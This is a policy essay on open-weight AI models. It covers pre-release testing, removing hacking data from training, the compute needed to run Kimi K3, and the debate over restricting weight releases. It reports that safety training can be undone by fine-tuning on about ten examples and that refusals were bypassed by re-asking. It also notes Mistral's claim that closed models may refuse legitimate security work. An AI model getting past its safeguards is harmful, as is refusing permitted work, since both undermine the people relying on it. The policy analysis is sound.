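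Developers can also test or weaken a model before they publish it. Mistral scheduled about three weeks of testing with security experts, developers and government authorities. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Mistral instead trained Large 4 further in defensive security and taught it to refuse malicious requests. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of them.

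That refusal rate is for the model as Mistral published it. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is probably more durable, since a user then has to teach the model the missing skill instead of just getting it to stop refusing. But it also takes that skill away from people who want to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

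Governments can test a model before its weights are published if the developer gives them time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Neither institute could have stopped the release if the result had been worse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly did not cover open models.

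### How few chips a copy needs

The last reply is that stolen or published weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running them for many users takes many chips, so controls could apply to the chips instead. These controls would work less well against an attacker who needs to run only a few copies of the model.

Kimi K3's file is 1,561 gigabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. The easiest way to run it is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models. Eight B300s fit in one server and have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the work in progress. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran the model on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Those 32 chips are a thousandth of the 32,000 H100s that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would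 occupy for 90 days, and far fewer than the 750 or so chips at which the American rule on remote access applies. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but Northflank, another hosting company, reads this as advice for a commercial service and not as a minimum.

Limits on hardware could therefore stop somebody from running 10,000 separate copies of Kimi K3 at once, which would take 80,000 B300s, but they could hardly stop a small group from running one copy to plan an attack. Running a model this capable will also take less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A chip register would not include these cards.

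Gomes suggests building controls into future chips so that they could run only small jobs without approval. This would limit large operations if most chips had the feature. But a limit low enough to block one copy of a large model would also block much ordinary work, and chips already sold would not have the feature.

### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of restriction point out that nobody can undo a release. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and publishing weights sooner would shorten that time. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

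Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answers that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Mistral argues that closed providers may refuse legitimate security work, leaving defenders dependent on the providers' rules. AISI also accepts that open models have benefits. Users can keep their data private and adapt a model to their needs, and researchers can study its weights directly.

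Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction could make the world less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and just 30 have AI chips in them, so open models are the most practical way for much of the world to control its own AI. If governments cut off that supply, Gomes expects people to turn to foreign services and informal channels that are harder to monitor. The evidence for this includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions fail to reduce the number of people with dangerous abilities.

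Gomes points out that Qi and colleagues also removed the safety training from a closed model, using the retraining service that OpenAI sold to customers. This is a fair criticism of such services, but the companies that run them can check what customers submit, close accounts or end the service. Mistral and Amazon have no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

Restriction is difficult in practice because companies in China, France and the United States all publish strong models. If one government banned publication, users could switch to another country's models within months. Nuclear exporters had the same problem in the 1970s and needed common rules to solve it.

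The argument for restriction also depends on the type of danger. A few months' warning is useful against hacking because software makers can fix the weaknesses that AI finds, and open models can help them do it. The same warning would help much less against a new biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. If a model could give serious help with such a weapon, a published copy and a rented server might be all someone needed to get that help, and no later agreement could recall the file.
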